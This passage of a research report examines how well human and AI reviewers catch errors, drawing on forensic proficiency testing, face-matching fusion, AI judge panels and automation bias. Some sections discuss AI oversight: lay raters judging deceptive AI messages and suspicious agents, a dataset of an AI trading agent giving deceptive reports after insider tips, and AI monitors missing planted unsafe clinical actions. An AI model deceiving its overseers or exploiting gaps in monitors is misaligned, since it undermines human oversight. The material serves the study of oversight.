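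*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports the same general pattern in an experiment where people answered 40 estimation questions. Even crowds of two were more accurate than individuals, but adding members beyond 20 made very little difference.

Whether a crowd can match a specialist depends on the gap in accuracy between the specialist and the crowd's individual members, as well as on the correlation. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined diagnoses that doctors and medical students had given independently for the same online cases. Groups of two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of nonspecialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialist's own field. Ten students could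 not beat a facial examiner, probably because the gap between a student and an examiner is much larger than the gap between a doctor from another field and a specialist. The median examiner's *d′* is more than three times the median student's.

Fingerprints are an even harder case. In the tests by Growns and colleagues, fingerprint specialists had an average *d′* of 2.91 and novices 0.38. By the formula, 59 novices with uncorrelated errors would be needed to match one specialist, and if the correlation between their errors were above about 0.017, no number of novices would be enough. If checking code is like checking fingerprints, as the previous section suggested, then adding more non-programmers is a poor substitute for asking one programmer.

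### Judges of unequal skill

The formula above assumes equal judges, and real pairs are rarely equal. For two judges with different scores *d*₁ and *d*₂ and the same amount of noise, the average of their ratings has

*d′* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / √(2(1 + *r*)).

Averaging two judges' ratings with equal weight beats using the better judge alone only if the weaker judge's sensitivity (*d′*) is more than √(2(1 + *r*)) − 1 times the better judge's, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. The threshold is 41% when their errors are uncorrelated and 73% when the correlation is 0.5. Below the threshold, the average is less accurate than the better judge's rating because the weaker judge adds more noise than information.

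Researchers found this pattern in several fields before anyone tested it on faces. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, pairs of people made a visual judgment together, and the researchers added noise to what one of them saw. The pairs did significantly worse than their better member in one version of the experiment, and neither better nor worse in the other. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that pooled readings of spine images beat the best reader in the group when the readers were similarly accurate, and fell short of the best reader when they were not. Pooling still beat the average reader, so an organisation that doesn't know who its best reader is should pool anyway.

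Under the proximal accuracy rule, which Phillips and colleagues named in a 2025 paper, two judges gain from combining their ratings only when they are similarly accurate on their own. The researchers tested the rule with ratings from 73 people who had judged 84 pairs of faces, with 30 seconds for each pair. These were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained people attending a meeting on face identification. The researchers formed every possible pair of people, averaged each pair's ratings, and compared the accuracy (AUC) of the result with that of the better member alone. The benefit shrank as the difference in skill grew, with a correlation of −0.74. When they averaged each person's ratings with a face recognition algorithm's scores, the correlation was −0.90.

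The algorithm had an AUC of 0.947. People with an AUC of 0.855 or higher could still improve on its results, but most of those who scored lower made them worse.

That limit suggests that an organisation could average in the people who fall within the useful range and let the machine decide alone in place of the others. With this selective fusion, the mean AUC was 0.969 and no combination scored below 0.947, the machine's own level. When the researchers fused everyone with the machine, the mean was only slightly lower, at 0.962, but the lowest score fell to 0.874, and 18 of the 73 combinations were less accurate than the machine alone.

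The best limit varies between tests. On the 2018 test, where the machine scored 0.958, it was 0.188 rather than 0.092, so people who scored as low as 0.770 could help. Indiscriminate fusion did more damage on this test, averaging 0.944, which was worse than the machine alone, while selective fusion averaged 0.975. In both cases the researchers chose the limit by trying different values on the same people whose results they reported, so an organisation that set its limit in advance should expect a somewhat smaller advantage.

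Pairing people well can also improve on their individual accuracy without a machine. The best possible set of human pairs averaged 0.973 on the 84-pair test, about the same as selective fusion with the machine, while random pairs averaged 0.946. The researchers found the best set by calculating the combined score of every possible pair, which requires test results for everyone, and few employers have those.

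### What happens as machines improve

As the machine improves, a person must be more accurate to help it. At the limit of the useful range on the 84-pair test, the person's *d′* was about 65% of the machine's. If that proportion held, a person would need an AUC of about 0.94 to help a machine that scored 0.99, and about 0.98 to help one that scored 0.999. The median examiner's 0.93 on the 2018 test would have been high enough to help a machine that scored 0.947, but not either of those more accurate machines. This is a rough projection, since the 2018 test was different and its limit was more generous. Even so, each improvement in the machine pushes more people out of the useful range, eventually including the experts.

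The rule applies when both judges count equally in the average. A weighted average gives the weaker judge less weight, and with good weights it can always do at least as well as the better judge alone. But setting the weights requires knowing how accurate each judge is, and a very weak judge ends up with hardly any influence.

Averaging also uses every judge's opinion on every case, even though a reviewer who is worse than the machine overall may be better on some recognisable kind of case. An organisation could give that reviewer only those cases. Towler and colleagues found that examiners, superrecognizers and algorithms reached similar accuracy in very different ways, which suggests that they make mistakes on different faces.

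### Lay raters and AI models on safety tasks

A human and an AI together can be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this on tasks that resemble AI oversight, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. In July and August 2026 they collected 35,613 judgments from 416 lay raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters judged whether an AI model's message was deceptive, whether an agent was doing something suspicious, or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Other items tested facts, cultural knowledge or reasoning.

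The raters were paid participants recruited through Prolific, an online service, from its pool of people who do AI-related tasks. Three judged each item unaided, and another three judged it with each of two kinds of AI help. The "human" answer was the most common of the three. The AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not the strongest available by then.

Without help, the human answers were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet's on 65.3%. Both were right on 49.8%, only the humans on 12.7%, only Sonnet on 15.5%, and neither on 22.0%. A system that chose the correct answer whenever either source had it would have scored 78.0%, almost 13 points above Sonnet alone.

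That figure is an upper limit, and lucky guesses inflate it. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing separate coins, each scores 50%, but at least one of them is right 75% of the time. Some of the humans' 12.7% is probably lucky guesses that no system could pick out in advance. The researchers also looked for datasets on which both sources made many mistakes. They required a screening model to score below 70%, and dropped a test of hidden backdoors in code because the model got 95.8% of it right. On tasks that AI does well, people would have fewer errors to correct.

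Even so, the lay raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, despite being less accurate than Gemini overall. The correlation between the humans' errors and either model's was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On the items held out for testing, a system that picked the correct source whenever at least one was right would have been right 79.1% of the time with Sonnet and the humans, and 74.9% with the two models. A system that chooses between sources instead of averaging them can therefore gain more from a less accurate judge that makes different errors than from a more accurate one that makes the same errors.

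The results varied widely by task. The table shows the percentage of held-out items that each source got right on six of the datasets.

| Task | One lay rater | Three lay raters | Sonnet | Right source always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot carry out this plan? | 82.9 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Factual questions that need a search | 71.2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| Cultural knowledge | 60.2 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 83.7 |
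| Which of two replies did the user prefer? | 47.0 | 46.1 | 53.4 | 70.4 |
| Is this AI message deceptive? | 45.8 | 46.9 | 46.6 | 61.5 |
| Bias and fairness questions from law and medicine | 37.9 | 37.9 | 84.5 | 91.4 |

The first two columns show the effect of pooling answers on AI oversight tasks. Taking the most common of three answers added 9 to 11 points on facts and cultural knowledge, about one point on deception, and nothing on user preferences and fairness. On those last three tasks, single raters did no better than guessing between two options, so a vote among them was still a guess. Deception is the task where organisations might most want human help, but neither the crowd nor Sonnet could do it.

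Some of the disagreements came from different levels of caution. On household tasks that named specific objects and actions, the humans refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that the humans accepted. But the humans also refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet rightly accepted, while Sonnet refused one that the humans rightly accepted. Sonnet was more cautious when judging reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips. It wrongly called 31 reports deceptive that the humans correctly judged honest, and it caught four deceptive reports that the humans missed. An organisation that cares far more about one kind of error could use these differences, for instance by letting either the humans or Sonnet veto a robot's plan.

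### Why the ceiling was out of reach

To approach 78%, a system has to identify when to trust the human over the model. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of routing each item to one or the other, mostly by comparing how confident the two were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, the routed answers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source, even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results. Routing did help slightly in some cases. Over all held-out items, routing between Sonnet and unaided raters scored about 68%, one point above Sonnet alone and 11 points below the ceiling.

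Confidence was a weak guide because the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, and agreement among the three human raters had an AUC of 0.64. On unsafe robot tasks, one routing rule missed 39 cases where a human could have corrected Sonnet, because the model had given the same wrong answer all five times. With Gemini, another rule learned to choose the AI every time and missed all 418 available corrections. Having a language model route questions by their content, using patterns from an earlier study, did no better overall than using the AI alone.

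AI assistance made the raters' judgments less useful as a check. One method showed them up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument, in random order and without the model's confidence. The other used Gemini to break the task into smaller questions and fill in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy was similar in all three conditions, at 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

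Within those totals, the raters' answers had shifted towards the model's. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, but raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time. With the method that used Gemini, raters' accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On items the model got right, raters improved by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. As a result, the share of all items on which humans could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the accuracy possible by always choosing correctly between the rater and Sonnet fell from 78% to about 72%.

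Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the preference task. The system had often already answered the smaller questions for people, including 96% of those on cultural knowledge. Both methods did help on the fairness questions, raising accuracy by more than 30 points where unaided people had done very badly.

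The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted judgments in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so differences between the raters could explain some of the change. These differences are unlikely to explain all of it, because the drop is large and appears with both methods.

The study didn't test specialists, so its results don't show how many of the AI's errors trained reviewers would correct, or whether their mistakes would overlap with the AI's more than lay raters' mistakes do. Specialists would presumably do better on fairness questions drawn from law and medicine, which lay raters answered correctly 38% of the time. It is harder to guess whether they would do better on deception, because it isn't clear who the specialists would be.

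### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so developers often ask several models to vote on whether an output is good. The pooling formula also applies to them, and their errors are highly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similarly correlated models would be worth no more than about 2.6.

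Unanimity was weak evidence that the models were right. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. The best single model matched or beat the panel on every dataset, scoring 84.2% against the panel's 77.7% on one of them. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on the same material are equivalent to four to six independent judges. That estimate uses simulated annotators, whose answers were drawn at random from the pooled human answers, and real people may share more habits than the simulation allows.

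Using models from different companies helped less than one might expect. In each of the three most correlated pairs in the panel, the two models came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten openly available models, but at that level ten judges still provide only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

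The limit also applies to larger panels. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models on the same kind of task were worth about two independent votes. Choosing members better helped more than adding members. Replacing at most two members of a panel of the five or seven most accurate models made the panel more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The removed models ranked among the top six individually, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. So a weaker judge can improve a panel if the stronger candidates only repeat one another. The proximal accuracy rule does not capture this because it is a rule about pairs.

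Voting can make a shared weakness worse. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors, including wrong patients, tenfold doses and skipped laboratory checks, in otherwise correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. Six AI models then judged the faulty records and the correct originals. The best single judge scored 0.81 (hit rate minus false alarm rate). All six combined reached only about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. When the error was a misreported clinical value, individual judges caught it 49% of the time on average, but a majority vote caught it only 35% of the time, because most judges missed the same errors and outvoted the few that caught them.

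Adding a different kind of check helped much more. Ghafouri also ran a program that applied fixed rules, such as whether the required laboratory result had been looked up before an order. The program caught 71% of the planted errors and the judges' majority caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The majority caught every wrong medical code, while the program caught none. However, the program found 70% of misreported values, twice as many as the majority. The experiment could not measure the program's false alarms, because Ghafouri accepted a record as correct only if the program had already passed it.

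## Testing whether reviewers are competent

An organisation has to know how accurate each reviewer is to pair reviewers well or to decide whose judgment to average with a machine's. Most employers know only what is on a person's CV. Forensic laboratories have run proficiency tests using cases with known answers for decades, and they have learned a lot about how such tests can give misleading results.

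### Credentials and measured skill

In *The Proficiency of Experts*, law professors Garrett and Mitchell (2018) argue that American courts pick expert witnesses on the wrong evidence. Judges usually accept degrees, training and years of experience. Garrett and Mitchell want proof that the witness gives right answers, and does so more often than a layperson would. Other fields already require proof of proficiency. Court interpreters have to pass language examinations, and a 1967 federal law made proficiency testing compulsory for many medical laboratories.

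The argument for testing experts is strongest when they rely on subjective judgment. If a laboratory instrument gives a wrong reading, someone else can go through the procedure and find the fault. But no one can retrace how a fingerprint examiner decided that two prints were similar enough, so the only way to measure the examiner's accuracy is to test them on prints whose source is known. Most people who review AI outputs also rely on judgments that others can't retrace.

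Garrett and Mitchell collected the results of 39 fingerprint tests that a private company, Collaborative Testing Services, ran from 1995 to 2016. On average, 7% of participants matched at least one print to the wrong person, and 7% missed at least one true match. On the worst tests, 23% made a false match. These results contradict examiners' long-standing claim in court that their method was infallible.

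These percentages are shares of participants, not of answers. A typical test had about 12 prints, so if 7% of participants made one mistake each, only about 0.6% of the answers were wrong. CTS itself warns against treating its results as error rates, and some critics attribute many of the mistakes to clerical slips. Garrett and Mitchell accept that a good score doesn't guarantee a right answer in a particular case, but they argue that someone who regularly does badly on tests is unlikely to become reliable in the courtroom.

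### Two large fingerprint studies

Fingerprint examiners often review the output of software that searches a database and lists the prints most similar to one from a crime scene. The examiner decides whether any of them matches. After the FBI matched a print from the 2004 Madrid bombing to the wrong man, a review committee recommended measuring how often examiners make mistakes.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each. The researchers made the non-matching pairs difficult by using lookalikes from searches of a database of more than 58 million people. The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the true matches.

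Five examiners made all the false matches, but 85% missed at least one true match. In a survey for the study, 65% of participants had said they weren't aware of missing one since their training. Many examiners probably never hear about their missed matches, because laboratories often don't have a second person check a decision to rule someone out.

Years of experience were not significantly related to accuracy, which supports Garrett and Mitchell. Professional certification was somewhat more informative, since certified examiners reached a definite conclusion more often than the others and were not significantly less accurate.

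No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught all six. Missed matches overlapped more. If examiners' errors were unrelated, two examiners would both wrongly rule out about 0.3% of matching pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimated the real figure at 0.85%, because many examiners got the same pairs wrong. Correlated errors limit how much any pool of judges can catch, but a second check is still well worth having here.

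*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli et al., 2025) repeated the exercise with 156 examiners and the FBI's newer, larger database. Each examiner received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) notes that the examiners did not know these proportions, so they could not use them to guess.

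| Response | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 62.6% | 0.2% (false matches) |
| Different fingers | 4.2% (missed matches) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not usable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The improvement since 2011 is smaller than the difference between 7.5% and 4.2%, because the earlier figure leaves out prints that examiners had judged unusable. As a share of all responses, the 2011 rate was 5.3%. The researchers found no evidence that false matches had increased, which could have happened because a bigger database turns up closer lookalikes. One participant made most of the false matches, so few participants had a rate close to the 0.2% average.

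### What "inconclusive" does to an error rate

In the 2025 study, examiners gave no definite answer on about a third of the matching pairs. The error rate depends heavily on how one treats those responses. The table below shows the rate recalculated in four ways from the percentages above.

| Way of counting | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Errors as a share of all responses | 4.2% | 0.2% |
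| Leaving out unusable prints | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Leaving out inconclusive answers too | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Leaving out unusable prints, counting inconclusive as wrong | 26% | 16% |

Researchers have defended many ways of scoring inconclusive answers. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* lists proposals to ignore them, to count them always as right or always as wrong, and to judge each one by whether the evidence justified it. One dispute concerns handwriting examiners, who wrongly attributed two people's writing to one person in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that leaving inconclusive answers in the total effectively counts them as correct. Without them, the rate is 114 of 3,166, or 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had not counted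 inconclusive answers as correct, because including them also lowers the rate of correct answers.

Both calculations are sound, but quoting only one of them is misleading. A reviewer who answers "inconclusive" every time makes no errors. One examiner in the 2011 study came close to this, never wrongly ruling out a match but confirming only 16% of the matching pairs and ruling out only 5% of the non-matching ones. An employer should therefore look at three figures for each reviewer: how often they are right, how often they are wrong, and how often they decline to answer. In AI review, declining to answer is useful if someone else can take the case, but that person's time costs money.

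### Why announced tests flatter

Test providers have a reason to make tests easy, because the laboratories being tested pay for them. The president of CTS told a national commission that he had been under commercial pressure to make tests easy. According to Garrett and Mitchell, the company's prints were usually much clearer than those from real crime scenes, and one participant in 1999 commented, "Quite easy!" In 2010, 29% of participants failed to identify one particular print correctly, and CTS left it out of the scoring.

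The 2011 study gives an idea of how much easier the company's tests were. At that study's miss rate of 7.5%, about 60% of examiners would miss at least one match on a test with 12 true matches. On the CTS tests, an average of 7% did. The comparison is rough, because some CTS prints had no match in the set and Ulery and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, but the gap is very large.

People may also work differently when they know they are being tested. CTS sent its tests by post, with no time limit or supervision, so participants could take extra care or ask a colleague, and one person's score could reflect several people's work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study that sent laboratories both announced samples and samples disguised as routine work. The laboratories made more errors of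 both kinds on the disguised samples.

Some examiners believe that announced tests exaggerate errors because people resent the interruption and rush. That may be true of individuals, but the 1977 result is evidence against it as a general rule. The two large fingerprint studies and the European face-matching test were also announced, so their error rates may be somewhat lower than in ordinary work.

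### Houston's blind tests

In a blind test, the reviewer doesn't know that the case is a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began running such tests in 2015. Hundl and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Staff in the center's Quality Division, which is separate from its laboratories, study how police normally submit each kind of evidence.
2. They invent a case. The police records system provides a case number, a website generates a false name, and an online map supplies an address.
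3. They make the evidence, so that they know the right answer. For alcohol tests they buy blood with a known concentration. For fingerprints, volunteers on the staff leave prints after registering their own in the local database under false names.
4. They package the evidence as the police would and take it to the police property room. The request for analysis carries the name of a real officer who has agreed to this.
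5. An analyst receives the case among the day's other work, and the Quality Division compares the report with the expected result.

By 2018 the center aimed to make test cases equal to 5% of its monthly casework. Analysts had completed 901 by the end of that year, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. Clues included unusually neat handwriting on some forms and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. Analysts who spot a test get a Starbucks gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar. The Quality Division uses their reports to make the tests more realistic. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff.

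Blind tests also cover steps that an announced test skips. In one drugs case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box on the form asking for fingerprint work, and the center then added another check. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics center at Iowa State University, summarizes a blind-testing study of fingerprint work that found a larger weakness. When examiners ran prints through a search system, the right person appeared among its top ten results only 41.7% of the time, and even skilled examiners can't confirm a match that the software never shows them.

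But the firearms results show that "satisfactory" is a generous standard. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 cases from December 2015 to June 2021. Examiners compared fired bullets and cartridge cases under a microscope to decide whether they came from the same gun.

| Truth | Comparisons | Right | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 (31%) | 0 |
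| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 (74%) | 0 |
| Item not suitable for comparison | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The examiners reached no wrong conclusions, but 40.3% of all 558 answers were inconclusive. Leaving out the 29 unsuitable items, which had no yes-or-no answer, raises that to 42.5%. When the guns were different, examiners said so only about a quarter of the time, so an innocent gun owner would usually have been neither accused nor cleared. If the examiners had been checking an AI that declared every pair a match, they would have caught 26% of its errors and raised no false alarms.

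Neuman and colleagues defend the inconclusive answers on the grounds that the center deliberately included difficult items and that some guns mark bullets so poorly that a careful examiner should not decide. Examiners gave inconclusive answers 62% of the time for bullets and 22% for cartridge cases, which touch more parts of the gun and so carry more marks. This defence seems fair, but the examiners gave no wrong answers partly because they so often declined to answer.

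### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a reviewer's true error rate is *p*. The chance of getting through *n* independent tests without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a reviewer makes no errors in *n* tests, one can be 95% confident that the reviewer's true error rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A reviewer therefore needs 300 tests without an error to show an error rate under 1%, and 3,000 to show one under 0.1%. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

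Houston's 51 firearms cases put an upper limit of about 6% on the share of cases with errors. Using the 558 comparisons instead would make the limit look much lower, but they were not independent, since examiners compared the same bullet with several others. The evidence on individuals is far weaker. The examiner who led the most test cases had 11, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 24%. (For so few tests, the exact formula is better than 3/*n*.) Two examiners also agreed on every conclusion, so the results reflect the work of pairs rather than individuals. Houston's programme therefore provides quite a lot of evidence about the laboratory, but very little about whether one examiner is better than another.

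### Planting errors in AI review

Planting an error in an AI output is much easier than planting a test case in Houston, where staff have to disguise their handwriting and carry parcels to a property room. A tester can copy a real output, change a dose or delete a "not", and put it in the reviewer's queue. Ulery and colleagues noted that fully electronic casework could make such tests practical. The software has to withdraw the altered output after the reviewer has decided, or a planted diagnosis could end up in somebody's medical record.

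Dong and colleagues' experiment with an AI system that scores teaching videos shows how such a test might work. The 12 experts knew the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. A tester could therefore raise or lower a reviewer's hit rate by planting bigger or smaller errors.

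Choosing errors that resemble the system's own is harder. The researchers discarded planted errors that experts could not verify from the video alone, which was fair to the experts but removed some of the most troublesome cases. One real video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts who rated it without AI help accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI system caught the mistake. The best source of test items is probably a file of errors that the AI made and someone later discovered, though it would still leave out errors nobody has discovered.

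The proportion of planted errors also affects the results. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were wrong, and at the experts' hit and false alarm rates, nearly 60% of flags would be right. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, about 4% of flags would be right at the same rates. People may also become more suspicious when a test contains many errors, as may have happened to the volunteers who checked face matches for Edakoth and colleagues. Spreading a few planted errors over many weeks would give a more realistic result, but judging any one reviewer would then take a long time under the 3/*n* rule.

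Testers should score the version that the reviewer finally approves, because a reviewer can notice an error without correcting it. The experts in the teaching study changed 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they changed after seeing a sound score. They had little reason to change anything, because they had rated the videos themselves before they saw the AI's scores, and keeping a good rating was the right response to a bad suggestion. Most reviewers, however, start from the AI's output, so if they do nothing the error stays. The medical summariser in London spotted the false diagnosis but saved it anyway, and would have received full marks on a test that recorded only what reviewers notice.

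Reviewers' skill seems fairly stable. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated roughly 90% of their decisions. The model may change more than the reviewer in that time. A reviewer who passed a test on last year's model may do worse on this year's simply because the obvious errors have gone. Similarly, volunteers caught fewer of the false face matches that survive strict security settings. It would make sense to collect new errors and retest reviewers whenever a model changes substantially.

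### Whether users can be tested

An organisation can't test its users in the same way. They never agreed to be tested, and a false answer about their medicine or taxes could harm them before anyone withdrew it. Nobody assigned them to check answers, so a failure to report an error may only mean that they had no time. On personal matters, the tester may not know the right answer. The organisation could invite volunteers to an announced test, but these would be its most willing users, and they would check more carefully than usual.

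Specialists can check each user's reports and keep a record of the results. This gives the share of a user's flags that are right, which is enough to decide whose next report to read first. It doesn't give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many errors the user saw and let pass. Most users will also report too rarely to build much of a record. At 95% confidence, someone with five correct reports and no wrong ones could still be wrong up to 45% of the time.

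Users as a group are easier to measure. When a company discovers that a fault affected 2,000 answers, for example, it can count how many of the people who received them complained before the discovery. The share who complained is the group's hit rate on real errors, and measuring it puts no one at risk. However, this rate covers only faults that were discovered. Users' complaints may have led to those discoveries, in which case the rate would overstate how well users catch errors.

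### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with that competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

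Under the Act, these duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists individually, which include biometric identification. On that timetable, neither rule is binding yet in December 2026.

The Act prescribes no proficiency test or pass mark for overseers. It lists competence separately from training, so a course certificate alone is arguably not enough. Without a test, though, a certificate may be the only evidence of competence an organisation has. Everyone who took the half-day face-matching course that Towler and colleagues studied could have received a certificate, but the course did not make participants measurably better as a group.

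The value of the two-person rule depends on whether the second person judges independently. In Houston's firearms section, the second examiner normally sees the first one's conclusions. Among the 51 blind test cases, Neuman and colleagues found only one documented consultation caused by differing conclusions after record-keeping began in 2018. When the center hid the first examiner's conclusions, the two examiners disagreed and had to consult in eight of 40 cases. Managers chose those 40, so they may have been harder than usual, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people tend to go along with an answer they have already seen. The Act requires separate verification but doesn't explicitly require hiding the first person's answer from the second.

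## Whether expertise protects against trusting the machine

In Houston's firearms laboratory, second examiners disagreed with the first examiner far more often when they couldn't see that examiner's conclusion. Most people who review AI outputs do see the machine's answer before they start. Organisations that hire specialists for this work are counting on them to resist a wrong answer that would fool an ordinary user.

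### When following a machine is a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgment or the evidence should overrule it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision software.

Following a machine is often sensible. Suppose a doctor gets 80% of cases right alone, an AI gets 95% right, and the doctor can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Copying the AI every time raises the doctor's accuracy to 95%, even though the doctor then repeats all the AI's errors, including some they would have avoided alone. So a drop in accuracy on the cases the machine gets wrong doesn't prove bias. Better evidence would be that people ignored visible signs of an error, or trusted an answer more because it came from a machine.

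For a reviewer, though, even sensible copying is a failure, because someone who copies every answer never catches an error.

Most real cases are less extreme. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), physicians classified fatty deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports. The junior physicians' most common error, mistaking the most advanced type for a less advanced one, occurred 88 times without help and 21 times with an AI model. But of their 800 readings, 33 (4.1%) were right without the AI and wrong with it, mostly on ambiguous cases. Senior physicians showed a similar pattern. The AI probably helped overall, but a reviewer is supposed to prevent errors like those 33.

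### Why people go along with it

People who see an answer before they examine a case tend to start from that answer and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. They may also look mainly for evidence that supports it.

Attention drops when errors are rare. If reading an output carefully takes five minutes and one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer who misses nothing finds an error about every 50 minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding one takes more than eight hours. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the business professor Gérard Cachon argues that employees realise errors are rare and put in less effort, so motivating them to inspect carefully becomes more expensive as AI improves. The same could happen to users who must approve one request after another from an AI agent.

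A reviewer may also assume that the developer has tested the system thoroughly, while the developer relies on the reviewer to catch what the tests missed, so neither takes full responsibility for errors.

### Wrong marks from a colleague or a machine

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a machine's mistakes less than a colleague's. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. They told some teachers, chosen at random, that the score came from a colleague and the others that it came from an AI grading system, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

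The proposed score was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2.

When the score was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points to the error, or 22% of the average error under the human label. The unadjusted difference is about 14%.

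When the score was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, and the difference was not statistically significant. That estimate alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But a combined analysis found that the effect of the label depended on whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

The label had a small effect compared with seeing any score at all. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by three points. Teachers shown a harsh score from a colleague were still off by almost 1.5 points, even with the list of correct answers in front of them. Anchoring on the proposed score probably caused more error than any special trust in machines.

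The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and little or no effect on other teachers. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning". The paper describes the result more cautiously because some of these subgroup estimates overlap. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

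The experiment shows that professionals can leave an error in place even when they have everything they need to correct it. Because all the participants were teachers, it can't show whether lay people would have done worse.

### A machine that got steadily worse

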